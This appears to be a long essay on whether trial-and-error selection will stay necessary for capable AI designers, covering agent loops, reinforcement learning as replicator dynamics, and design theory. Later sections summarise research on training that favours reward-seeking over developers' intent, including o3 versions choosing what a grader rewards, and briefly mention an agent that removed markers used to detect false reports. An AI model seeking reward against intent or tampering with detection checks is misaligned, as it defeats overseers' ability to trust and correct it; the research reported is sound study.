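An agent's plans and explanations can look more useful than they are. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the result in numbers, write the code, test it and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stopped, another agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem. The task was to find short recurring patterns in DNA that mark where certain proteins attach. The system wrote an algorithm that was more accurate than the widely used tool STREME and ran 11 times as fast.

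Smith then tested whether the scientific routine had produced this success. In a preregistered experiment, he compared ten versions of the agent loop with a baseline, the best of repeated single attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the baseline. The complete routine did worse than the baseline and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version had no routine and gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

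Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample and recombine what they learned in training, so AlphaEvolve's designers were right to rely on populations and external selection. But one biological problem is too little evidence for such a general claim. His best version also had no population, so its success is better evidence for inheriting from the last attempt than for islands or archives. His result is consistent with AgenticEvolve's if agents benefit mainly from new information. An agent can learn from an experiment where bins waste space, but it learns nothing new about the problem by writing down a prediction. If this is right, more capable agents will need fewer trials when they can learn from each one, and extra steps that only organise their reasoning will add little.

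### Teams of agents and formal proofs

Useful quantum programs often can't be tested in the ordinary way because they may be too large for any existing quantum computer to run or any ordinary computer to simulate. In November 2026, Google therefore had teams of agents based on Gemini 4 write each program together with a machine-checked proof of its correctness and resource use (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*). A separate verifier also checked that the agents had not weakened the statement they had to prove.

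The agents tried to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which take many resources to run on error-corrected quantum computers. They reduced this product by a factor of 290 for calculating an arcsine, and by factors of 11.8, 8.2 and 2.5 for simulations used in fusion, photochemistry and drug metabolism.

The fusion result came largely from an insight about physics. The earlier program allowed for every state its qubits could represent, including impossible ones with many electrons in the same place. The agents' program moves the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space, where at most two can occupy any point, and uses this limit to cut the number of repeated steps by a factor of 12.8. Each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates, but the number of qubits falls from 5,650 to 4,338. Together these give 12.8 ÷ 1.42 × 5,650 ÷ 4,338 ≈ 11.7, almost all of the improvement.

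In this search, each researcher chose how to organise a team, from a single agent to a hierarchy with different agents working on different parts. No fixed controller ran the search. The teams worked independently but shared a wiki that held the best verified program for each problem, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. New teams could start from the best program on the wiki. Teams also criticised each other's proposals in scheduled conferences.

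This arrangement still has variation, inheritance and selection. Different teams tried different programs, the wiki served as an archive, and verified cost determined which program was best for others to build on. Even with a strong model and exact proofs, the agents improved the fusion program over many iterations rather than going straight from the specification to their best answer. One large improvement, at iteration 49, does not appear in the final version.

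The arcsine result also shows how much fast testing can contribute. The agents first considered only a restricted type of circuit that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, which reduced the cost from more than 108 million to 415,000. They then lifted the restriction and relied on proofs, which reduced it by a further 11%, to 370,000. Shirobokov and colleagues compared their programs with the best published ones, so these numbers measure progress over earlier work. They don't show whether Gemini 4 would have done as well inside a fixed evolutionary loop.

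## Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling as selection

Google's quantum-programming teams varied programs and built on the best ones, though no one had set up an evolutionary loop. Far more common methods may work the same way. Many AI systems generate several answers and keep one, and reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models. If these methods count as variation and selection, then variation and selection are much more common in AI development than methods labeled "evolutionary".

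### Keeping the best answers

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question, an evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The evaluator may be a test or a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. If the evaluator always recognises a correct answer, the success rate equals pass@n, the probability that at least one of the n answers is correct. A model that is right 10% of the time reaches 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, with four answers. But its weights stay the same, so each new answer still has a 10% chance of being correct.

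Rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning adds inheritance, because the developer has the model write many answers, discards the poor ones and trains the model on the rest. Suppose the developer always keeps the best of four answers, and the model learns to reproduce exactly the mixture it is trained on. Its success rate on one attempt rises from 10% to 34%. Taking the best of four from the new model then gives a success rate of 81%, the same as taking the best of 16 from the original. Real training reproduces the mixture less perfectly, so the gains are smaller.

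| Method | What varies | What the next round inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Answers to one question | Nothing |
| Rejection sampling and fine-tuning | Answers to many questions | Weights trained to imitate the kept answers |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | Groups of answers to many questions | Weights moved toward better answers and away from worse ones |

### The replicator equation

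Reinforcement learning has a mathematical link to evolution, which is clearest when a model has a fixed list of possible answers. Answer i has probability pᵢ and advantage Aᵢ, which measures how good its reward is. Suppose a training step multiplies each probability by exp(ηAᵢ), where η is the step size, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ exp(ηAᵢ) / Σ pⱼ exp(ηAⱼ).

For small η, exp(ηA) is about 1 + ηA. The sum in the denominator is then about 1 + ηĀ, where Ā = Σ pⱼAⱼ is the mean advantage, so

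pᵢ′ − pᵢ ≈ ηpᵢ(Aᵢ − Ā).

Dividing by η and letting the steps shrink toward zero gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(Aᵢ − Ā).

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which pᵢ is a type's share of the population and Aᵢ is its fitness. A type's share grows in proportion to its current size and its fitness advantage over the population mean. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces the connection between this equation and learning rules to a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin.

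Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 10% and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The rewards can be used in place of advantages, because subtracting the mean from every reward cancels out when the weights are normalized. With a step size of 1, the correct answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e, or 0.272, while the other answers keep a total weight of 0.9. The correct answer's new probability is 0.272/1.172, or about 23%. The small-step formula gives 19%, because a step of 1 isn't small. Three more steps raise the probability to 45%, 69% and 86%.

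Ordinary policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, follow this equation only approximately. They adjust the logits, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities, and an answer contributes only when the model samples it. If each answer has its own logit, that logit rises on average by ηpᵢ(Aᵢ − Ā). The extra factor pᵢ makes rare answers gain probability more slowly. If all the wrong answers are treated as one, the same step of 1 raises the correct answer's probability from 10% to only about 12%.

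A neural network also has no separate logit for each complete answer. Its answers share weights, so making one more likely changes the probabilities of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes this coupling and the noise from random batches, and obtains stochastic "replicator-like dynamics". With this coupling, an answer can become more common because similar answers to other questions earned rewards.

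### How selection uses up variation

Under the replicator equation, the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards:

dĀ/dt = Σ Aᵢpᵢ(Aᵢ − Ā) = Var(A).

When a share p of answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the variance in reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the answers are correct and about 0.01 when 99% are. As selection raises the share of correct answers above half, it therefore reduces the variation it depends on. GRPO eventually produces groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them.

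Researchers measure the remaining variety by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Ba and colleagues quote an approximation from Cui and colleagues (2025) for the change in one step of an ordinary policy gradient:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log pᵢ, pᵢAᵢ).

If the answers that are already common also receive the highest rewards, the covariance between probability and reward is positive and entropy falls. Repeated falls produce entropy collapse. A rare answer that succeeds can raise entropy for a while. With only two possible answers, one correct and one wrong, entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit as the probability of the correct answer grows from 10% to 50%, then falls to 0.29 bits at 95%.

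Training can also reduce variety among equally good answers. Suppose a model uses one correct method 40% of the time, another 10% of the time, and is wrong the rest of the time. Under the replicator equation, both methods grow at the same rate, so the first stays four times as common. An ordinary policy gradient update with a step size of 1 raises their logits by 0.20 and 0.05, which makes the first 4.6 times as common. The second method keeps getting rarer relative to the first even though it scores just as well, and it may be the only one that works on some other problem. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

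The loss of variety can spread to subjects outside the training data. When Ba and colleagues trained a model on school maths with GRPO, its entropy on science questions fell substantially, whereas it stayed largely stable under evolution strategies. One remedy is to add an entropy reward to the training objective. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* matches this with the replicator–mutator equation, which adds mutation to selection.

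### New abilities or more reliable ones

Selection can't increase something that never appears. If a model gives a correct answer once in a million tries, a group of eight answers has about a 1 in 125,000 chance of containing one. Some researchers therefore think that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) supported this view by showing that reinforcement learning raised success when models had one try at a problem but not when they had many.

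Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the improvement from reinforcement learning on physics and competition maths into three parts. "Finishing" means reaching an answer before the token limit, and "reliability" means being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the number of problems that the trained model solved but the original failed in all eight tries, minus the number for which the reverse was true. Yang found gains in finishing and reliability but rarely in reach. The trained model alone solved 144 physics problems, but in a random sample of its apparently new reasoning steps, nine out of ten also occurred in the original model's answers.

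The variety of the starting model's outputs also seems to matter. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on choosing a model to train with reinforcement learning. A higher score after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, did not reliably predict a better final result. Pass@k with a large k, the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is correct, was a better predictor. This would be expected if training selects from what the model can already produce.

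*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) traces most of the improvement from RL to a few decisions that the original model would not make. Its intervention on those decisions, RL-REPLACE, recovered 85–100% of the single-try gain in each of four years of the AIME maths contest. With 16 tries, the original model with this intervention never did worse than the RL-trained model. The original model could evidently carry out most of each solution but needed help at a few points, and choosing well at those points could itself count as a new ability.

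Many small improvements may also add up to something new. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps, each with an independent 1% chance. The model would find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on other problems rewards the steps separately and raises the chance of each to 50%, the chance of the whole solution becomes about 3%. The model could already produce each step before training, but no realistic number of attempts would have combined them. Under Yang's test, the solution would count as new reach, even though his search for new steps would find none.

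The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw is not inevitable. When Ba and colleagues used GRPO on harder maths problems, their DeepSeek model solved slightly more problems within 32 tries than it had before the training. AlphaGo's combination of reinforcement learning and tree search also kept producing new strategies. The language-model evidence of 2025 and 2026 favours amplification in the training runs researchers have examined, but it doesn't establish a limit on what longer training with new problems could produce.

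### How unrewarded traits spread

Selection can also spread a trait that the evaluator never scores, such as answer length. In the earlier example, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 23%. If 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones are long, the share of long answers also rises, from 35% to about 42%.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, T its average over all answers, and ω the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Then

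ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The first term measures selection, because it is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The second term measures changes in the trait within the same answer, so it is zero for a fixed property of the text, such as length.

The main experiment trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. It learned no such habit when they were right 10% of the time or 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Following correct suggestions earned rewards during training, so the habit was a useful shortcut rather than a trait that merely accompanied correct answers.

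The Price equation matched the measured changes to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means always following the suggestion. In a second experiment, on 15 internal features of a larger model, predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98. But the equation holds for any change in probabilities, even a random one, so the close match shows that the researchers estimated its terms well, not that training works like evolution. The equation also can't forecast a training run, because calculating ω requires the updated model.

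*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to predict the effects of reinforcement learning from how common a behaviour is before training and its selective advantage, meaning how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. This method was more accurate than using the behaviour's initial frequency alone. The report compares predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study which training pressures make a trait more common. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses these pressures as measurable quantities. They verified it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in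 many environments. One such strategy is to work out what earns a reward and do that, whatever the developers intended.

A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts with a probability of 10%, and a general strategy starts with 0.1%. Each update multiplies the weight of every successful strategy by e. After 12 updates in one environment, the trick is still 100 times as likely as the general strategy. If the 12 updates are instead spread over 12 environments, each with its own trick, then each trick benefits from one update and the general strategy from all 12. The general strategy becomes about 600 times as likely as any of the tricks. This assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy carries over fully between environments.

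*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in another toy model. Reward-seeking could start very rare and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Shorter or less varied training could explain the different result, but so could many other differences between the two models.

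### One network and no offspring

Unlike individuals in biology and in most evolutionary search, a language model's answers do not pass on copies of themselves. In reinforcement learning, they influence one network's weights, and the developer then discards them. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) draws the same distinction in economics, where the replicator equation describes how behaviours spread among many traders, while reinforcement learning describes how a single agent updates its policy.

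*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a real population of "organisms". Each organism trains a language model that has to reproduce the organism's genes, and copying errors provide the variation. Selection improved replication, helped by two errors that each disabled two genes. But one mutant that had destroyed its own genes, and so barely trained its model, took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. GRPO can damage a model, but not in this way, because its updates don't require the network to copy itself.

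Reinforcement learning also assigns credit differently from evolutionary search, which keeps or discards a whole candidate, including any useless changes. GRPO also credits lucky steps in an answer along with good ones, but backpropagation adjusts each weight separately, and even wrong answers contribute to the update. Trials are still necessary because the developer can't know an answer's reward until the model has written it. Reinforcement learning is therefore good evidence that today's training depends on trying things and scoring them, but weak evidence that it needs a population of candidates.

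## What persistence does and does not show about capable designers

AI developers try things, score them and build on the results throughout their work, from training models to rewriting the code in their data centres. It is tempting to conclude that every designer, however capable, will have to do the same. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Highly skilled developers use variation and selection.
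2. They do so because they can't foresee which candidates will work.
3. Greater ability will not remove that limit.

If all three premises are true, highly capable designers will still need variation and selection. Anyone can check what developers do, but their reasons are harder to establish, and the designers described in the last premise don't exist yet.

### What developers do

The significance of skilled developers using variation and selection depends on how broadly those terms are defined. In the narrow sense, a search must keep a population of candidates and make new ones from old ones. Google does this with AlphaEvolve, but no leading developer has announced that it trains its main models this way. In matched-budget tests, elaborate populations had no reliable advantage over always modifying the best program. In the broad sense, anyone who tries several things and keeps what works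 is using variation and selection. This includes reinforcement learning, which roughly follows the replicator equation, but also everyday activities such as trying on shoes.

If evolutionary search is defined broadly, the argument is trivial because almost nothing could count against it. A more useful definition requires the designer to make several candidates, test them, and use the results to decide which to keep or build on. A hiker who plans a route on a map and walks it once doesn't meet this definition, even if she considered other routes. Today's AI developers clearly meet it, but later designers might not.

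### Why they do it

Developers may lack foresight, but they may also find testing cheaper than thinking. Suppose each attempt costs g to generate and e to evaluate, and succeeds with an independent probability p. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per success = (g + e)/p.

A designer can make quick guesses for $0.10 each, of which 1% work, or careful designs for $5 each, of which 10% work. The better choice depends on how much it costs to test each one.

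| Cost of one test | Quick guesses, per success | Careful designs, per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $110 | $60 |
| $0.01 | $11 | About $50 |

The designer is equally capable in both rows. Thinking carefully is the better method when a test costs a dollar, and trying about a hundred guesses is better when a test costs a cent. The two methods cost the same when a test costs about 44 cents.

Even a designer with perfect foresight might keep guessing. If every careful design worked, each success would still cost $5.01 when a test costs one cent. Quick guesses cost less per success once about 2.2% of them work, and a designer that good at careful work would probably also guess well. Selection can therefore persist simply because testing is cheap, long after the designer is able to work out the answer.

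We can learn more about a designer's foresight when tests are expensive. If a test costs $1,000, quick guesses cost about $100,000 per success and careful designs about $10,000. Developers face a similar situation when they pretrain large language models, and they extrapolate the best settings from small models instead of training twenty large ones. So they can replace some trials with foresight when they have to, although this foresight comes from smaller-scale trials.

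The cost model assumes that the evaluator is always right. Suppose instead that it passes one failure in a thousand, and each mistake costs $1,000 to find and undo. Quick guesses produce 99 failures for every success, which adds $99 to the expected cost of each success, while careful designs produce nine, which adds $9. With one-cent tests, the totals are $110 and $59, so careful design is again cheaper.

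Tests on small models can also favor the wrong design for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements to AI training help large models a great deal but do little for small ones, or even harm them. In his hypothetical example, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the computation. If a rival design made training 1.2 times as efficient at both sizes, a developer who relied on small runs would choose the rival. Someone who understood why the benefit grows with scale could avoid this mistake without doing the large run.

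In other cases, developers can't foresee what will work. The inventors of AdamW's rivals, for example, expected much larger gains than careful tests later found, and nobody knew beforehand which priority function would produce a record cap set. The premise about foresight is therefore true of only some uses of selection, and the fact that developers use selection doesn't show which ones.

### Computation for research

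AI research itself may need tests as well as ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that software progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers supply the ideas, and computation runs the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

If AI makes labour ten times as productive and computation stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. Making progress ten times as fast takes ten times as much of both. In a formula of this kind, the best share of the budget for each input equals its exponent, so a company would spend 45% on computation no matter how little good ideas cost, and would use better designers to run more tests. Tadepalli expects Anthropic to do this, and argues that extra computation explains much of the recent acceleration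 in its research.

But the formula assumes that progress requires both tests and ideas. It gives no progress without computation, however good the ideas are, so it can't be used to prove that foresight will never replace tests.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though he credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Smaller final runs would leave more computation for experiments. However, the same processors also run the AI models that generate ideas and write code, so a laboratory's demand for computation doesn't show how many candidates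 it tests.

### Trial and error in thought

The psychologist Donald Campbell made the most general case that ability can't remove the need for trials. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he argued that every real gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. He called a variation "blind" if it is no more likely to occur where it would succeed than where it would fail, which does not mean it has to be random.

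Campbell used the example of a ship's radar, which sends its beam in every direction because nobody knows yet where the rocks are. The captain can then steer a safe course at the first attempt, but only because the beam has already swept the area the ship would otherwise have had to explore. Campbell thought that vision works similarly, and that a thinker tries out ideas on a mental model of the world instead of on the world.

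If he was right, a more capable designer runs her trials in her head instead of in the workshop. But then most of the practical claim fails, because a designer who builds one bridge after rejecting a hundred in thought doesn't need a population of bridges or a test that destroys them.

Campbell's defenders can reply that her mental model came from earlier trials. *The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts that people rarely try things at random, because they have expectations about what will work. It traces those expectations to previous successes and failures. Following Campbell, it postulates that all knowledge comes from blind trials at some earlier stage. This may be a good account of where knowledge comes from, but it doesn't imply that people who have the knowledge must repeat the trials. For example, an engineer today can look up the formula for a beam instead of repeating the tests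 that generations of engineers ran.

The dispute has lasted partly because the word "blind" was vague. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) tries to fix this by describing each idea with three quantities: how likely the thinker was to produce it, how useful it proves to be, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. Blindness then becomes a matter of degree. A highly "sighted" idea was likely, useful and already known to be useful, while a highly creative idea is useful but was unlikely, and the thinker did not know its value beforehand.

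Simonton's definitions of creativity build in the need for testing. If a designer already knew that an idea would work, the idea wouldn't count as highly creative, however valuable it was. A company that wants a faster chip has no reason to care whether the design was creative in this sense. The definitions therefore give much stronger support to the claim that creativity needs selection than to the claim that good design needs it.

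### Unplanned discovery

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman applied the lesson of their deceptive maze to human invention in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Vacuum tubes made the first electronic computers possible, for example, but the people who invented the tubes weren't trying to build computers. Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting interesting discoveries instead of measuring progress toward a distant goal.

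Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, repeats one of their examples. Someone who tried to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting for high IQ scores would make no progress, because every bacterium would score zero. Clune adds that rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because it came from work on radar.

These examples show that the inventors of the time couldn't foresee the route, but not that it was impossible to foresee. Microwaves heat food because of the properties of water and of electromagnetic waves, and a designer who understood both well enough might have deduced the oven without any radar. The examples are also successes picked in hindsight, so they are weak evidence of how often undirected work succeeds. Clune himself thinks that aiming at a particular task can work when the learner is already fairly close to the skill the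 task requires.

Stanley and Lehman's argument is stronger when nobody has the missing knowledge. A designer can't deduce an oven from undiscovered facts about water, and may not know which facts to look for, so it helps to investigate several things without knowing which will matter. The argument therefore gives designers working beyond current knowledge a reason to keep variety, but that reason weakens for each problem as people come to understand it.

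Clune's main proposal is to build algorithms that generate AI by learning its architecture, learning methods and training environments. He is optimistic because learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision, and because natural evolution has already produced general intelligence once. When he wrote, a model found by automated search also held the accuracy record on ImageNet.

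That record now looks like weaker support, since random search later came close to evolved architectures and the human-designed Transformer became the basis of nearly all language models. But Clune expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term, so these results don't refute him. Evolution's success on Earth shows that it can produce intelligence, given what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", but not whether anything else can. Clune does not think the outer loop of an AI-generating algorithm has to be evolution, and notes that policy gradients can do the same job.

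### Foresight as a better optimiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, emphasises how inefficient evolution is compared with intelligence. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he considers a mutation that raises an organism's fitness by 3%. It has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread through a population of 100,000, it takes about

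2 ln(100,000)/0.03 ≈ 768 generations.

A mutation that is useful only in combination with another may not spread until the other is common, but a human programmer can design a machine with hundreds of interdependent parts in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people's ability to design one part in anticipation of another, change several parts together, find the source of a problem, learn from a single test, and judge which changes are worth trying. Language models that edit code now have these abilities to some degree, which is why they succeed where random mutation fails. But the programmer in his comparison still runs tests and tries changes. The comparison shows that intelligence needs far fewer trials than natural selection does, not that it needs only one.

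His way of measuring optimisation can separate the contributions of knowledge and testing. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and counts how many times the possibilities must be halved to reach that fraction. A fraction of one in 1,024, for example, takes ten halvings, or 10 bits.

In the earlier example of a program with five bugs, a random edit had about a 1-in-3.2-million chance of fixing them all at once, so finding such an edit takes about 21.6 bits of information. If a language model writes such an edit once in ten attempts, its knowledge supplies about 18.3 of those bits and testing supplies the other 3.3.

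This also answers the objection that informed edits are really design. They are mostly design, but testing is still needed to identify the edits that work. Testing must supply 6.6 bits of information if a designer succeeds 1% of the time, 1 bit if the designer succeeds half the time, and none if the designer is always right. AlphaEvolve's use of selection is therefore good evidence that its models can't yet supply the last few bits themselves, though it is poor evidence for blind variation.

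Those last bits can still be very useful, because each one halves the remaining possibilities. A designer who has no further knowledge can get them only by testing.

### The Bitter Lesson on both sides

People who expect search to persist and people who expect foresight to replace it can both cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers build in what they know because it helps at first, then fall behind as computation gets cheaper. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen writes that the methods that keep winning use brute-force computation, "notably search and learning".

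The word "search" supports the first group. If more computation keeps favouring search over clever design, developers with more computation should search more. Clune cites Sutton because an algorithm that generates AI could use almost any amount of computation.

The word "learning" supports the other group. Sutton warns against knowledge that people build in by hand, not knowledge that a machine acquires for itself. A machine that has learned enough can predict which attempts will fail and skip them. AlphaGo, for example, learned to judge Go moves and positions, which let it examine far fewer continuations.

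The essay doesn't settle which of the two will matter more. Its central example of search is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves without using a population or inheritance, and most modern learning uses gradient descent. Sutton's current work doesn't point to evolutionary search either. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Such an agent needs trials, but it can learn from them without competing against a population.

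### What no free lunch implies

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by David Wolpert and William Macready (1997), proves that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. This result might seem to prove that foresight has a limit.

A case with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. Each either works or doesn't, so there are eight possible situations. One searcher tests A and then B, and another tests A and then C. Each searcher finds a working candidate in six of the eight situations. Choosing the second test based on the result for A doesn't help, because that result gives no information about B or C.

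If both searchers learn that C works exactly when A does, only four situations remain. Testing A and B finds a working candidate in three of them, while testing A and C does so in only two. Knowing how the scores are related has made testing A and B the better method.

The theorem implies that no search method has an advantage without some assumption about the problem. It does not support evolutionary search, which does no better than random testing when averaged over all possible problems. Evolution works when good candidates tend to have good neighbours, which is also an assumption about the problem.

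The theorem also does not imply that capable designers must fail on real problems, because it averages equally over every assignment of scores, and nearly all of these are patternless. Bridges, programs and proteins follow regular laws that a designer can learn. The theorem also covers only searchers who learn from scores. A designer who can read the evaluator's code may need no tests at all, like the searcher who finds the 20-bit string written in it.

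### Designers far better than today's

Present AI models and their developers may be poor guides to much more capable designers. Navigators used the stars before satellite positioning, but it would have been wrong to infer that every future navigator must. Asking what a designer doesn't know helps us judge whether greater ability can remove the need for trials.

Sometimes the designer lacks skill. A language model, for example, may overlook a standard technique or write a program with an obvious bug. Better designers make fewer of these mistakes, so trials that only catch them should disappear. AlphaEvolve made fewer calls when it used a stronger model, which is consistent with this.

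A designer may also know all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them, as when looking for the largest group in a network whose members are all linked to each other. A better designer may discover a faster method, as people have for many such problems, but she can't count on one existing. The case for a lasting need to test is strongest when working out the result takes longer than running the test, because even an extremely capable designer then has good reason to test.

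In other cases, the designer needs a fact she can learn only by observation, such as next year's shopping habits, which nobody can deduce from a retailer's source code. But she can observe without selecting among candidates. An engineer who doesn't know the strength of a new alloy can measure one sample, put the result into her equations and design a single bridge. The agents that ran their own experiments before submitting programs worked partly in this way, and they needed far fewer scored submissions.

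Greater ability should therefore remove some trials and turn others into measurements, but it can't guarantee a shortcut through every hard calculation. How many trials remain depends on which problems the designer takes on, and capable designers have usually moved on to harder ones. The premise that ability will never remove the need for trials is too strong for any given problem, but more plausible for whatever problems are at the limit of a designer's ability. Even there, it supports testing in general more than the use of populations and archives in particular.

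### Selection as a tool and as an outside force

A dog breeder who wants calm dogs uses selection as a tool. She chooses which dogs will have puppies, and she can change her goal or stop breeding. Variation and selection also shaped the wolves from which dogs descend, but nobody set a goal for that process or controlled it.

Nearly all the evidence about AI developers concerns their use of selection as a tool. The engineers who used AlphaEvolve to schedule jobs in data centres decided what counted as a good schedule, ended the search and deployed the result. Their use of selection is no evidence that selection was acting on them. Even if very capable designers always need evolutionary search for some problems, it doesn't follow that selection will control what those designers become or want.

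Selection could act on designers even if they had no use for evolutionary search themselves. A designer with perfect foresight might never run such a search, but customers could still choose among many such designers, and developers could copy the popular ones and drop the rest. Whether this happens depends on who makes the copies, how the copies differ, and what determines which survive.

Competition alone doesn't produce cumulative selection. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that such selection needs faithful inheritance over many generations and differences that consistently affect how much each individual reproduces. Companies compete fiercely, but a successful company doesn't produce thousands of near-copies of itself. AI models are much easier to copy, but exact copies don't vary, so selection among them would need another source of differences,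 such as further training.

The same AI system can be both a designer and a candidate for selection. A coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine designs changes to its own code, but a benchmark that people chose determines whether its descendants get tested further. The agent that removed the markers used to detect false reports was both a designer and a candidate whose high score would have favoured its offspring. Organon's agent could rewrite its rules for selecting programs but not the evaluator that judged them. A breeder can change the goal or stop, but neither agent could.

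An engineer can end her own search whenever she likes, but a company that stops improving its models may lose ground to rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has therefore proposed that AI laboratories adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes shared measures of this kind but sees drawbacks in basing the limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Such limits would restrain competition between developers, but each developer could still use as much variation and selection within them as it found useful.
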